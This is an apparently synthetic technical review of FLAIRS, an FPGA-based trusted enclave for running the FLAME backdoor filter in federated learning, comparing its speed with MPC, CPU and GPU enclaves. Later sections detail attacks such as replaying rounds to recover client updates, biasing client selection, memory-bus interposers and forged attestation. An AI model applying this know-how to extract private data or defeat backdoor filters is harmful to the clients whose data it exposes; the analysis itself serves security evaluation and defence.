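The FPGA in AWS's F1 machines has at most 382 megabits of on-chip memory, or about 48 MB, which is enough for only four complete 11 MB updates to the CIFAR-10 network. A designer could work within this limit by feeding the cascade one slice of every update at a time and adding up the partial dot products.

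### What Li and colleagues built

The prototype implements the whole FLAME algorithm on one board. Li and colleagues measured how long the circuits ran and how long it took to move data to and from the FPGA. They don't report times for attestation, key exchange, encryption or decryption, nor do they report the backdoor's success rate or the model's accuracy. It would have been useful to check that the simplified clustering accepts the same clients as the original.

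They argue that $m$ FPGAs could reduce the time by almost a factor of $m$, but they tested only one. The claim is plausible for a few chips because the cosine and aggregation steps take up to 98% of the time and are easy to divide. If the remaining 2% stays on one chip, ten chips would be at most 8.5 times as fast, before counting the time they spend exchanging results. Clients would also have to attest every chip.

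Li and colleagues also state that their approach can run any backdoor defence. This is easiest to believe for rules based on distances. Krum, for example, needs the squared distance between two updates, and FLAIRS already computes everything required:

$$\|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2 = \|\Delta_i\|^2 + \|\Delta_j\|^2 - 2\,\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j$$

A method like CrowdGuard, which runs each client's model on real data, would need entirely different circuits. A new aggregation rule also requires a new bitstream, which someone has to check and clients have to attest.

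Li and colleagues rely on earlier work, such as ShEF and the trusted shell, to support their remaining claim that clients could attest such a system in a public cloud.

### Cloud FPGAs since FLAIRS

FLAIRS cites Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba as evidence that cloud FPGAs are widespread. Amazon has since expanded its offering. Its second-generation F2 machines have up to eight FPGAs each, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available* (2025) announces their availability in Frankfurt, Tokyo, Seoul and central Canada.

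Attestation remains a problem. On the older F1 machines, customers submitted a finished design and AWS turned it into an encrypted bitstream that the customers never saw, according to AWS re:Post, the company's support forum. Salus cannot work under this process because the customer's enclave has to edit the bitstream itself. On F2, AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide* gives a command for checking which image is on the chip, but the command runs on the rented machine, so a malicious operator could lie to remote clients about the result.

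AWS (2025) has also introduced signed attestation of the software on its machines, including those with GPUs and AI chips. If this works on F2, an attested program could run the command and report the result to the clients. The clients would then have to trust AWS but not the operator who rents the machine. This guarantee is weaker than the one ShEF is meant to provide, but it may be enough for some hospitals.

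Microsoft's *FPGA attestation for Azure NP-Series VMs (Preview)* describes a service in which the customer submits a design, and Microsoft checks it and generates the bitstream. This assures Microsoft that the design is acceptable, but gives remote clients none of the proof they need. Microsoft plans to retire the NP-series machines on May 31, 2027, and recommends several GPU machines as replacements.

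No system published between 2024 and October 2026 seems to follow FLAIRS in combining an FPGA enclave with a backdoor filter for federated learning. *FLASH* and *FedBit* (2025) use FPGAs to speed up the encryption that lets a server add up updates it can't read, but this doesn't stop backdoors. *T-Edge* (2024) still describes FPGAs as lacking the kind of enclave that processors have, though work on securing the chips continues, for example in *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (2026).

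### Trusting hardware or trusting servers not to collude

Li and colleagues claim that FLAIRS protects privacy against a stronger adversary than MPC does. They compare it with the MPC version of FLAME, which relies on two servers to follow the protocol and not share their data. FLAIRS needs only one server, and its operator may control all the software and break any rule. The table shows whether the clients' updates stay private against different attackers.

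| Attacker | FLAME with MPC | FLAIRS |
|---|---|---|
| An operator who controls one server's software and departs from the protocol | No guarantee | Private |
| Operators who pool everything their software can read | Exposed | Private |
| An operator who follows the protocol but physically probes one server | Private | No guarantee |
| A chip manufacturer that leaks its keys | Private | Exposed |

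FLAIRS is stronger than FLAME's MPC protocol against attacks through software but weaker against attacks on the hardware. In MPC, someone who takes one server apart finds only random-looking shares, while the FPGA and its processor handle complete updates. The comparison in the first row also depends on the MPC protocol, since ELSA uses two servers and allows for malicious ones. Li and colleagues' claim is therefore correct for malicious software in FLAME's protocol but too broad for MPC in general.

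It also matters who owns the machine. If the operator keeps the server in its own building, it seems arbitrary to assume that the operator will attack the software but never open the case. If the operator rents the FPGA from a cloud provider, the assumption is more reasonable, because the provider's staff control physical access. But then the clients are relying on the operator and the provider not to collude, much like the non-collusion assumption in MPC.

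ShEF could narrow the gap because its threat model includes an attacker with physical access to the FPGA. It protects data in memory outside the chip and doesn't rely on a processor enclave, though it still assumes that the manufacturer, the supply chain and the chip's physical package are trustworthy. FLAIRS would have to change to benefit fully, because its scheduler decrypts every model on the processor. Li and colleagues mention that the scheduler could run as a circuit on the FPGA instead, but they didn't build that version.

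## What the protection costs in time

Li and colleagues argue for an FPGA mainly because of its speed. They timed FLAIRS on two of the datasets that Nguyen and colleagues had used for FLAME, and compared it with FLAME under MPC. The table below also gives times for FLAME as ordinary, unprotected software, which are sums of the step times in the first version of Nguyen and colleagues' paper. That version also covers word prediction on Reddit. All times are in seconds per round.

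| Data | Clients | FLAME under MPC | FLAME in ordinary software | FLAIRS | MPC time ÷ FLAIRS time | Software time ÷ FLAIRS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device traffic | 10 | 108.16 | 0.07 | 0.081 | 1,340 | 0.9 |
| Device traffic | 50 | 269.35 | 0.69 | 0.705 | 382 | 1.0 |
| Device traffic | 100 | 876.96 | 2.11 | 3.035 | 289 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 134.93 | 0.32 | 0.263 | 513 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 766.12 | 2.62 | 1.512 | 507 | 1.7 |
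| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 2,568.23 | 8.56 | not reported | | |
| Reddit | 10 | 519.92 | 2.35 | not reported | | |
| Reddit | 50 | 5,895.70 | 62.55 | not reported | | |
| Reddit | 100 | 22,081.65 | 252.13 | not reported | | |

### Where the factor of 507 comes from

For 50 CIFAR-10 models, FLAIRS was 507 times as fast as FLAME under MPC. Ordinary software lies between the two, so the speed-up splits into two factors:

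$$\frac{766.12}{1.512} = \frac{766.12}{2.62}\times\frac{2.62}{1.512} \approx 292 \times 1.73 \approx 507$$

Giving up MPC accounts for the factor of 292, and any enclave that runs FLAME at close to normal speed would gain nearly all of it. The FPGA itself contributes a factor of 1.7. On device traffic it contributes nothing, since with 100 clients ordinary software finished almost a second before the FPGA did. The whole speed-up of 289 there comes from dropping MPC.

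Li and colleagues mention the software time only for 50 CIFAR-10 models, the case where their chip compares best. The step times for that case, again in seconds, show where the chip saves time.

| Step | MPC | Ordinary software | FLAIRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distances | 603.54 | 0.80 | 1.235 |
| Clustering | 41.84 | 0.004 | 0.0015 |
| Clipping and averaging | 120.74 | 1.82 | 0.263 |
| Data transfer | | | 0.012 |

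The FPGA took longer than ordinary software to compute the distances, the task that was supposed to need special hardware, but it made up for this by clipping and averaging about seven times as fast. The steps don't correspond exactly, since FLAIRS computes the updates' lengths in the first step and the software computes them in the third. But computing the lengths takes only one pass through the data, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

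Neither implementation seems close to the limits of its hardware. Fifty CIFAR-10 updates total about 540 MB, so the software clipped and averaged them at roughly 0.3 GB per second, far below what ordinary server memory can deliver. The FPGA's memory connection carries 512 bits per cycle at 300 MHz, or 19.2 GB per second, enough to read all fifty updates in 28 milliseconds. Better engineering could speed up either one, so the factor of 1.7 between the two prototypes is weak evidence of which kind of hardware suits the task.

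The MPC times equal the sums of the step times that Nguyen and colleagues had published, so Li and colleagues probably reused those measurements. The setting was favourable to MPC because the two servers shared a local network with a 10-gigabit connection and a round trip of 0.2 milliseconds. The servers exchanged 325 GB for 50 CIFAR-10 models. Two independent organisations with a 1-gigabit connection would need between 22 and 43 minutes just to send that much, depending on how evenly the traffic is split between the two directions. MPC also slows the clients, because each one uploads two shares of its model at twice the usual precision. That is four times as much data as normal, unless the protocol replaces one share with a short seed, as FLiPD does.

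### What the FPGA's runtime leaves out

The times for FLAIRS include computation by the circuits, which Li and colleagues call the kernel, and data transfer between the controlling processor and the board's memory. They exclude attestation, key exchange, decryption and network communication.

Even the transfer time may be incomplete. It stayed between 10.7 and 12.3 milliseconds in all five tests, whether the board handled 10 models or 100. Moving 540 MB in 12 milliseconds would require 44 GB per second, more than twice the speed of the circuit's own memory connection. The measurement may cover only buffer setup, with the models already in memory.

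A rough estimate suggests that decryption adds little time. One core of a recent Intel server processor can decrypt about 13.9 GB per second, so it would take about 39 milliseconds to decrypt 540 MB and about as long to re-encrypt it for the FPGA. The small ARM processor on the FLAIRS board would be slower.

Protecting the data in the board's memory could add more time. ShEF's encryption slowed the test most similar to FLAME by up to 50%. The same slowdown would raise the time for 50 CIFAR-10 models from 1.5 to about 2.3 seconds, close to the 2.62 seconds that unprotected software takes.

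Attestation and start-up matter less, because clients don't have to wait for them in every round. Salus took 18.1 seconds to boot, which is negligible over a day of training. But if the operator splits the algorithm into several circuits and swaps them in and out of one chip, as Li and colleagues suggest for large models, loading the circuits would add time to every round. They report no timing for this from their prototype.

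### More clients

Li and colleagues state that their cascade computes the distances in time proportional to the number of clients. This is nearly true for CIFAR-10 between 10 and 50 clients, where the fivefold increase made the computation take 5.7 times as long. On device traffic, the same increase made it take 8.7 times as long. Doubling the clients from 50 to 100 then raised the total time from 0.705 to 3.035 seconds, a factor of 4.3.

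The increase is what one would expect from an algorithm whose work grows with the number of pairs of clients, which rises 4.04-fold, from 1,225 to 4,950, when the number of clients goes from 50 to 100. The cascade can't avoid this growth if it has too few stages. With ten, it would read 550 updates from memory for 100 clients, 3.7 times as many as for 50.

The distance step took 4.6 times as long with 100 clients as with 50, which a fixed number of stages can't fully explain. Li and colleagues don't say how many stages they built. If the 100-client design had room for only eight stages, it would need 676 reads, 4.5 times as many as the 50-client design with ten stages. Clipping and averaging also took 3.9 times as long, although that work should only double, probably because the chip could no longer keep the updates in its own memory after comparing them and had to fetch them again.

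Ordinary software slowed down less, by a factor of 3.0 on device traffic and 3.3 on CIFAR-10. The FPGA therefore becomes slower relative to software as the number of clients grows, at least in this prototype. For the missing case of 100 CIFAR-10 clients, a slowdown of 4.3 would give about 6.5 seconds on the FPGA, compared with 8.56 in software. Extrapolating from the distance step alone to 1,000 clients gives more than eight minutes on the FPGA and about four and a half in software. These estimates don't support the idea that one FPGA solves the scaling problem, though several chips could share the work.

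### Processor enclaves

Li and colleagues reject ordinary processor enclaves because of their "limited computation capacities" and call earlier defences of this kind impractical, but they don't report how long FLAME takes in a processor enclave. The seventh premise depends on how the FPGA enclave compares with a processor enclave, because that is the operator's alternative and it already avoids the slowness of MPC.

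Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, measured how much time current enclaves add to a whole training run. One server and three clients trained two image networks for 100 rounds, with every machine inside an enclave. Intel TDX increased training time by an average of about 13% for the larger network, a ResNet-18, and about 25% for the smaller one. The largest increase in any single case was 43%. Encrypting the connections between the machines added another 7% or 8%.

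Training the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 2 hours 1 minute without protection and 3 hours 36 minutes in SGX. Most of the delay came from the Gramine software layer, since the run took 3 hours 33 minutes with Gramine and no enclave. On the smaller network, the enclave itself added half an hour. FLAME needs little beyond arithmetic and sorting, so a small program written directly for SGX might avoid much of the delay from Gramine.

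The SGX servers in this comparison had newer processors with plenty of protected memory. Older chips have too little to hold 50 CIFAR-10 updates and would have to process them in slices. Casella cites a threefold slowdown for PPFL, which trains one layer at a time to fit in a small TrustZone enclave. Prakash and colleagues found that one SGX enclave could run DiverseFL's check for up to 316 clients without delaying training, but the work in that check grows only linearly with the number of clients.

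None of these experiments timed a rule that compares all pairs of updates, as FLAME does. If Casella's average overheads carried over to FLAME, 50 CIFAR-10 models would take about 3.0 to 3.3 seconds in TDX and about 5 in SGX with Gramine. The FPGA would be 2 to 3.5 times as fast. For 100 clients with device traffic, TDX would take about 2.5 seconds, still less than the FPGA's 3.035. AMD's SEV-SNP works much like TDX, so a similar overhead is plausible. These estimates could be far off, because training is mostly calculation, while FLAME mostly reads long lists from memory, which the enclave has to decrypt.

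A direct comparison of enclaves and MPC supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues trained a model with 50 cloud machines in three cities, connected at 200 megabits per second. With a single SGX enclave as the server, training reached 84.2% accuracy after about 1,210 seconds. A three-server MPC system had reached only 39% when they stopped it after 2,097 seconds. Replicating the enclave on several servers to resist tampering by the operator roughly doubled the training time, to about 2,350 seconds.

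### GPU enclaves

A GPU can compute FLAME's distances quickly, as one large matrix multiplication. Nvidia's H100 and its successors can extend an enclave from the processor to the GPU. The host must still run TDX or SEV-SNP, as *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains, so any overhead on the processor remains.

The GPU adds its own delays, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), mainly because everything that passes between it and the processor has to be encrypted and every operation takes longer to start. Asad and Grunseid measured both effects on Nvidia's B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), running the same work on the same machine with protection on and off. Encrypted transfers reached about 10 GB per second. Starting an operation took 15.7 microseconds with protection on and 3.45 with it off. The calculations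 themselves ran at practically full speed.

How much the protection slows a program depends on how the program uses the GPU. One of their test programs imitated a language model by starting about 181 small operations in each step. With protection on, each step took 2.41 times as long as without it, but only 1.04 times as long when the program submitted all the operations as a single package. This helps explain why published overheads differ so much. Asad and Grunseid report 1% to 3% for well-configured language models and 30% to 40% for some standard set-ups, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that response times rose by 21% to 30%.

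Overhead measurements are also easy to get wrong. Asad and Grunseid at first found a 16% overhead for a workload whose real overhead was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company that may benefit from low overhead figures.

Unlike a language model, FLAME would make one large transfer to the GPU and run few operations on it. Moving 540 MB at 10 GB per second takes 54 milliseconds. Even an inefficient program that started each of the 1,225 comparisons separately would add only 19 milliseconds. The calculations themselves would take the GPU negligible time, and clustering takes 4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A reasonable guess for the whole rule is therefore about a tenth of a second, a fifteenth of the time FLAIRS needed. With 1,000 clients, the GPU would have to load 10.8 GB, which would take about a second and fit easily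 in the B200's 183 GB of memory.

This remains an estimate until someone times FLAME on a protected GPU. A B200 is also newer and far more expensive than the board Li and colleagues used. Still, based on this estimate, the FPGA seems hard to justify on speed alone, unless the operator already owns one or wants to avoid trusting a GPU maker's enclave.

Experiments on a related task favour FPGAs more clearly. Zhang and colleagues found that FLASH, their FPGA design for encrypted federated learning, performed individual cryptographic operations up to 14.0 times as fast as a CPU and up to 3.4 times as fast as a GPU. Complete applications ran up to 6.8 and 2.0 times as fast, respectively, because they include work that the FPGA doesn't accelerate. But the GPU was an older Nvidia P4, and FLAME doesn't use the very long numbers that give an FPGA its advantage in cryptography.

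### Aggregation as part of a round

A faster aggregator shortens training noticeably only if aggregation takes up a large share of each round. In Casella's unprotected test with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, a round took 42 seconds, most of it local training, even though the clients were powerful servers. Communication took about one to five seconds per round across the tests. Ordinary software takes 0.32 seconds to screen ten updates from FLAME's CIFAR-10 network, which is about a quarter the size of that ResNet-18. Screening ten ResNet-18 updates would therefore add perhaps one or two seconds to a round, and an FPGA could save only part of that.

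Phones have slower connections, and one that uploads at 10 megabits per second needs about nine seconds to send an 11 MB update. A server with a 200-megabit-per-second connection, like the ones Wu and colleagues used, would need 22 seconds to receive fifty such updates. At Avent and colleagues' upper figures of 10,000 rounds in ten days, a round takes 86 seconds. Moving the work from software to an FPGA, which cuts it from 2.62 to 1.51 seconds per round, would then shorten training by 1.3%, or about three hours.

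The software could also do most of its work while waiting for updates. Phones report at different times, so the server can compare each update with the earlier ones as soon as it arrives. When the last of fifty updates comes in, only 49 of the 1,225 comparisons remain.

FLAME may also need extra rounds, regardless of hardware. In Nguyen and colleagues' test on device traffic with only honest clients, the model needed 1.67 more rounds on average, and at most four more, to come within 1% of its accuracy without the defence. A single extra round takes more time than an FPGA would save in dozens of rounds.

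Faster hardware becomes worthwhile when the model is large and many clients take part. For the word-prediction network, ordinary software took 62.55 seconds with 50 clients and 252.13 seconds with 100, mostly to compute distances. The 100-client time is almost three times as long as an 86-second round. With the smaller CIFAR-10 network, screening would probably take about as long as such a round with around 300 clients. Operators with workloads this large would benefit from an accelerator, but Li and colleagues tested neither the larger network nor more than 100 clients. Their distance circuit was also slower than software in every case they tested.

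With ten clients, ordinary software took at most 2.35 seconds, even for the word-prediction network. A federation of ten hospitals therefore does not need an FPGA for fast screening, and an ordinary processor enclave would be enough.

Such a federation might not need an enclave. With ten clients and the CIFAR-10 network, FLAME under MPC took 2 minutes 15 seconds per round, or less than 19 hours over 500 rounds. The fourth premise, that cryptography is too slow, is therefore weak for small federations whose members can find two operators they trust not to collude. The premise is much stronger for phones, because with 50 clients MPC would take nearly nine times as long as the 86-second round it must fit into. With 100 clients and the word-prediction network, it would take more than six hours.

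## How enclave protection can fail

The program in an enclave works on readable updates, so the clients' privacy depends on the hardware keeping the operator from reading them. But the operator controls everything around that hardware, including the operating system, the network, the disk and often the building. Some of the attacks this allows need only software, while others require opening the server's case for a few minutes.

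### Memory accesses that reveal a client's data

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory, but the operating system can still find out which parts the program is using. On SGX, it can narrow this down to a 64-byte block, which holds 16 parameters.

The operator's view of which memory the enclave accesses does no harm when the enclave averages complete updates, because the program goes through the parameters in the same order whatever their values are. Kato and colleagues found a leak when clients save bandwidth by sending only their largest changes, each with its position. If a client sends the entry (2, 0.4), the program adds 0.4 to the second total. The operator sees that access and learns that the client's data changed the second parameter a lot. Encoding the values differently doesn't help, because the program still has to change the same total.

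Different categories of data change different parameters. An operator with test images of each category can work out which parameters that category would change most and compare them with the positions it observed. On CIFAR-100, the attack was about 90% accurate when clients sent 1.25% of their parameters and almost 100% accurate when they sent 0.3%. On CIFAR-10, observing 64-byte blocks instead of exact positions made little difference. On handwritten digits, the operator needed only 100 test images in total. When clients held many categories, the attack usually found one of them but identified the full set less often.

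Clients can avoid the leak by sending complete updates, as they do in FLAIRS. Otherwise, the enclave needs a program that accesses memory in the same pattern for every input. The simplest such program visits every total for each entry it receives and changes only the one that entry belongs to. If 100 clients each send 1% of a million parameters, the enclave receives a million entries and keeps a million totals. Even if the program visits only one total per 64-byte block, it makes about 62 billion visits.

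Kato and colleagues sort the entries instead. Suppose the model has three parameters, and two clients send (2, 0.4) and (2, 0.1).

1. The program adds a zero entry for each parameter: (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0).
2. It sorts all five entries by position, using a fixed sequence of comparisons. This gives (1, 0), (2, 0.4), (2, 0.1), (2, 0), (3, 0).
3. It goes through the list once, adding up neighbours with the same position. The last of them receives the sum, and dummy entries replace the others: (1, 0), dummy, dummy, (2, 0.5), (3, 0).
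4. It sorts again, which moves the dummies to the end, and keeps the first three entries.

The operator sees the same memory accesses regardless of which parameters the clients sent. For 100 clients and about a million parameters, the program took a few seconds, less than a tenth of the time a general-purpose method for hiding memory accesses took. It slowed down sharply when the data outgrew the 96 MB available on the SGX machine. One test with a population of 10,000 clients took 290 seconds, but only about 10 seconds when the program processed the updates in groups of about 100.

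This protection covers only averaging. FLAME's distance calculations also use memory in a fixed order, because they work on complete updates, but its later steps may not. A straightforward program skips the rejected updates when it averages the rest, so the operator could see which ones it skipped and learn which hospitals' patients probably differ from the others'. The program could instead read every update and multiply the rejected ones by zero. The clustering would also need a fixed sequence of steps, as it does in MPC, but the enclave program can read the numbers directly, and 50 clients produce only 1,225 distances.

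### Running a round twice

An operator can also learn a client's update from the results the enclave is supposed to release. Wu and colleagues identify two weaknesses that make this possible. The operator delivers all messages to the enclave, so it can withhold some. The operator also stores the enclave's sealed state, so it can restart the enclave from an earlier point. Attestation detects neither, because the enclave's program hasn't changed.

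Suppose three clients send the updates 5, 7 and 60, and the enclave releases their average, 24. The operator restores the state from before the aggregation, holds back the third update and runs the round again. The average is now 6. The first run's total was 3 × 24 = 72 and the second's was 2 × 6 = 12, so the missing update is 60. For $k$ clients, with $G_1$ as the average of all the updates and $G_2$ as the average without client $j$,

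$$\Delta_j = k\,G_1 - (k-1)\,G_2$$

If the operator can rerun the aggregation with one client left out, it can subtract the new total from the original to get that client's update. One extra run per client reveals every update in the round. In a design like Papaya's, where the enclave only adds up masks, the same subtraction reveals a client's mask and therefore its update. If the enclave averages whatever has arrived by a deadline, the operator can isolate an update without a second run by letting it through and blocking the rest.

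FLAME's noise makes the subtraction harder but doesn't prevent it. Suppose ten clients train the CIFAR-10 network and the filter accepts all of them. At FLAME's setting for images, the noise in the two averages would leave an error about 22 times as long as a typical update. If the enclave draws new noise each time, the operator can repeat both runs and average the results. About 500 repetitions of each would reduce the error to the length of one update. At 0.32 seconds per run, that takes around five minutes, not counting restarts. This rough estimate assumes that leaving out a client doesn't change the median update length or which other clients the filter accepts.

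Krum leaks a client's update even if the aggregation runs only once. It adopts a single client's update, so anyone who sees the global model before and after the round can subtract one from the other and recover that update exactly. This doesn't identify the sender, but an operator can do so by rerunning the aggregation with one client left out at a time. If the result changes, the omitted client sent the chosen update. Krum then selects another update from the remaining clients, which the operator can recover and trace in the same way.

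Wu and colleagues put the maximum number of runs at $(k-1)!$, which has 63 digits for 50 clients. This greatly overstates the difficulty, because the operator needs at most 49 trials to identify the first client, 48 for the second and so on, or 1,225 in total. An enclave that refused to run with too few updates would stop the attack partway.

### Controlling who takes part

The operator can also defeat the backdoor filter by holding back messages. FLAME needs an honest majority, which it has when four of ten clients are malicious. But if the operator blocks three honest clients, four of the remaining seven are malicious. The enclave can't distinguish a blocked update from one that a client never sent.

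When the enclave chooses clients at random, the operator can restart it until it picks a group that suits the attack. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and ten are drawn per round, malicious clients make up at least half of the group in about one draw in 40. An operator who can repeat the draw could therefore get such a group in every round with about 40 attempts each time. The operator would need to collude with the malicious clients, but Li and colleagues allow for this in FLAIRS, where the operator may control a few clients.

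Wu and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy in their experiments and did not test backdoors. In one attack, the operator let in only 20 of the 50 clients chosen for each round. In the other, it excluded every client that held a certain category, such as trucks, and the researchers measured accuracy on that category alone. They proposed DIST-FL as a defence.

| Attack | Data | Accuracy with one enclave | Accuracy with DIST-FL |
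|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer clients | CIFAR-10 | 72% | 86.6% |
| Fewer clients | FEMNIST | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| One category excluded | CIFAR-10 | 12.5% | 84.0% |
| One category excluded | FEMNIST | 15.2% | 81.6% |

A model predictably does badly on a category it has hardly seen. The operator in that test knew which clients held the category, but Wu and colleagues argue that an operator could also find this out by repeating rounds without certain clients and comparing the models.

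The exact figures are less certain. The paper's text puts the first loss on CIFAR-10 at around 12%, but the reported accuracies differ by 14.6 points. The attacks supposedly ran for 30 rounds, yet DIST-FL's accuracy in the first test is identical to the paper's baseline after 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 500 on FEMNIST. The paper also describes FEMNIST as fashion images in ten classes, which fits a different dataset, Fashion-MNIST.

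### Preventing replay

DIST-FL replaces the single server with $2f+1$ servers, each with its own enclave. Up to $f$ of them may be malicious, so a group of three can include one malicious server. In each round, one server leads and announces which updates it has received, and the others send it any that are missing. It can start aggregating only when at least $f+1$ servers have reported, so at least one honest server has had the chance to supply a blocked update. The leading server's enclave then stores the encrypted result in a shared record that nobody can rewrite. The enclaves reveal the result only after this step and accept only one result per round.

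Training takes about twice as long as with a single enclave, mainly because of the extra coordination. Each round took 1.7 times as long for a 0.9 MB model and about twice as long for a 13.1 MB one. For the larger model, storing every client's update in the shared record, instead of just the result, took 14 times as long as using a single enclave.

DIST-FL also needs a majority of honest servers. If one company runs all three, it can manipulate them together, so clients need independent operators, much as they do with MPC. Collusion does less damage in DIST-FL than in MPC, where two servers can read an update by adding their shares. Colluding DIST-FL operators can't read an enclave's contents directly and have to extract updates by repeating rounds.

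Google's Gboard system has only one operator. The key service that Daly and colleagues describe keeps a record that this operator can't roll back, so the operator can't publish two versions of the same round and compare them.

Wu and colleagues accept that an earlier version of Google's design prevents replay but say that it still lets the operator bias the selection of clients. The new system may have the same weakness, because the operator stores the encrypted uploads and could presumably leave some out before training starts. Differential privacy limits what the operator could learn about any one person from the resulting model, but it doesn't make the selection fair.

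Takagi and Hasegawa's method for preventing replay has clients audit the enclave. They also compare several alternatives. A hardware counter could number the enclave's states, but Intel has deprecated the one built into SGX. A separate security chip could do the counting instead, but the operator could secretly connect the enclave to a chip in another machine. An enclave that never saves its state can't return to an old one, but it loses all its work in a crash.

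Losing a round's work when the enclave restarts might be acceptable for a rule like FLAME, which needs nothing from earlier rounds except the global model. If the enclave kept the clients' session keys only in its own memory, a restart would make the old encrypted updates unreadable. The clients' software would also have to refuse to send a second update for the same round. Otherwise the operator could fake a crash after seeing the result, ask everyone to upload again and leave one client out.

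### Attacks on the memory bus

Server memory sits outside the processor, so someone who opens the case can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot to observe or redirect memory traffic. Current server processors encrypt this traffic, but they do so deterministically. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this determinism as a major root cause of Battering RAM and TEE.fail, two attacks disclosed in 2025.

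With deterministic encryption, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 again to one location, an observer sees the first encrypted value return and knows that the location holds the original number again. An observer who also knows what the program writes at certain moments can build a dictionary that translates encrypted values into real ones.

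SGX on older PC processors didn't have this weakness because its encryption changed with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that chipmakers gave this up on servers to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The extra memory lets an enclave hold dozens of large updates, but with weaker encryption.

Researchers published three attacks of this kind in 2025. According to Intel, the WireTap researchers used an interposer to record encrypted traffic and built a dictionary from it. In Battering RAM, the interposer redirected memory accesses, which let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers took part, says the device costs less than €50. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack also works against AMD's SEV-SNP.

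Both attacks were limited to DDR4, an older type of memory, but the third, TEE.fail, extended WireTap's approach to DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 among those affected. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. An operator already has this control, though a thief might find it difficult to get.

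### Forged attestation

All three attacks threaten attestation keys, but TEE.fail had the widest consequences. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key behind Intel's attestation from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. They could then sign SGX and TDX reports for programs running with no protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine, even though a newer feature hides the virtual machine's encrypted memory from the operator's software.

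The attack also undermines GPU enclaves. Chuang and colleagues passed off a valid Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, then ran the supposedly protected work without protection. They forged the report from the processor enclave that verifies the GPU, so they didn't have to break the GPU itself. The GPU enclaves that look fastest for FLAME therefore have the same weakness.

An operator can forge a report without attacking the machine that aggregates the updates. It can take a key from one server, run an ordinary program on another, and sign a false report that the program is the published version of FLAME. The clients would check the signature and the hash, find nothing wrong, and encrypt their updates to a program whose memory the operator can read. The program could also leave out the filter or insert a backdoor.

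Enclaves on the clients are at risk too. CrowdGuard sends each client's model to enclaves on other clients' machines. A malicious hospital that owns its server could open the case and use an interposer to read the other hospitals' models. It could also forge the attestation meant to show that it trained correctly.

The chipmakers don't plan to fix these problems in current products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope and has said it can't change the memory encryption with a software update. SecurityWeek described both companies as apparently unconcerned about Battering RAM because it requires physical access.

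The chipmakers' position is consistent with their original claims, since they designed server enclaves for data centres whose operators keep the machines physically secure. But it doesn't help clients who distrust the people with physical access to the server and want an enclave for that reason.

The remaining option is to check where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure locations. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure users that a protected virtual machine runs in a real data centre, and *TEE Anchor* has organisations endorse particular machines. Such checks would let hospitals require that the machine be in a cloud provider's data centre, but they would then have to trust the provider's staff.

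### Attacks that need only software

Attestation keys can be exposed even without a physical attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from which AMD derives the attestation keys of its EPYC Milan server processors. The attack exploits a flaw in firmware decryption to run the attacker's code on the chip's security processor, then uses weak access controls to read the secret. Clients that accept SEV-SNP attestation may therefore have to reject this whole generation of processors, wherever the machines are.

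*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) found a less direct leak, caused by a flaw in the software module that manages Intel's protected virtual machines. A malicious virtual machine could use the flaw to read the module's memory one bit at a time, including cryptographic keys. Even part of a key can be enough to break the encryption. In 2022, Kato and colleagues assumed that updates to the processor's internal software would mostly address attacks that read an enclave's contents. The 2026 results suggest that operators have to keep installing such updates and that clients have to check for them.

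Protected virtual machines, like SGX, can also leak information through their patterns of activity. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have security limitations, and cite *SNPeek*, a 2026 analysis of side channels in privacy applications on protected virtual machines. They also mention side channels as a limit on programs that process each user's data in a way that outsiders can't inspect. Attestation can't rule out such a leak, because the correct program may itself produce it.

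### Weak points of FPGAs

An FPGA enclave avoids some of these problems because its designer chooses how to encrypt external memory, as with ShEF's Shield. If the encryption changes with every write, an interposer can't build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to plaintexts.

FLAIRS gains less from this because its scheduler first decrypts every model on the board's ARM processor. TrustZone controls which software can reach a protected part of memory, but it doesn't encrypt that memory by itself. If the processor writes a decrypted model to the board's main memory, even briefly, an interposer could read it directly.

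FPGAs have a side channel when two customers share a chip. All circuits on the chip draw from the same power supply, so when one works harder, the voltage drops slightly and signals in the others slow down. A neighbouring circuit can measure this delay with ordinary logic, without physical access to the board. The power that a decryption circuit uses depends partly on its key, so enough measurements can reveal the key, which can then be used to decrypt the clients' updates.

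The simplest protection is not to share the chip, and cloud providers generally rent a whole FPGA to one customer at a time. However, the provider's own circuit, the shell, still occupies part of the chip, and a malicious provider could hide a sensor there. Providers can inspect customers' designs for circuits that look like sensors, but this doesn't protect customers from the provider. A designer can also make the decryption circuit's power use depend less on the key, for example by mixing random values into the calculation, but this takes up more of the chip and may slow decryption.

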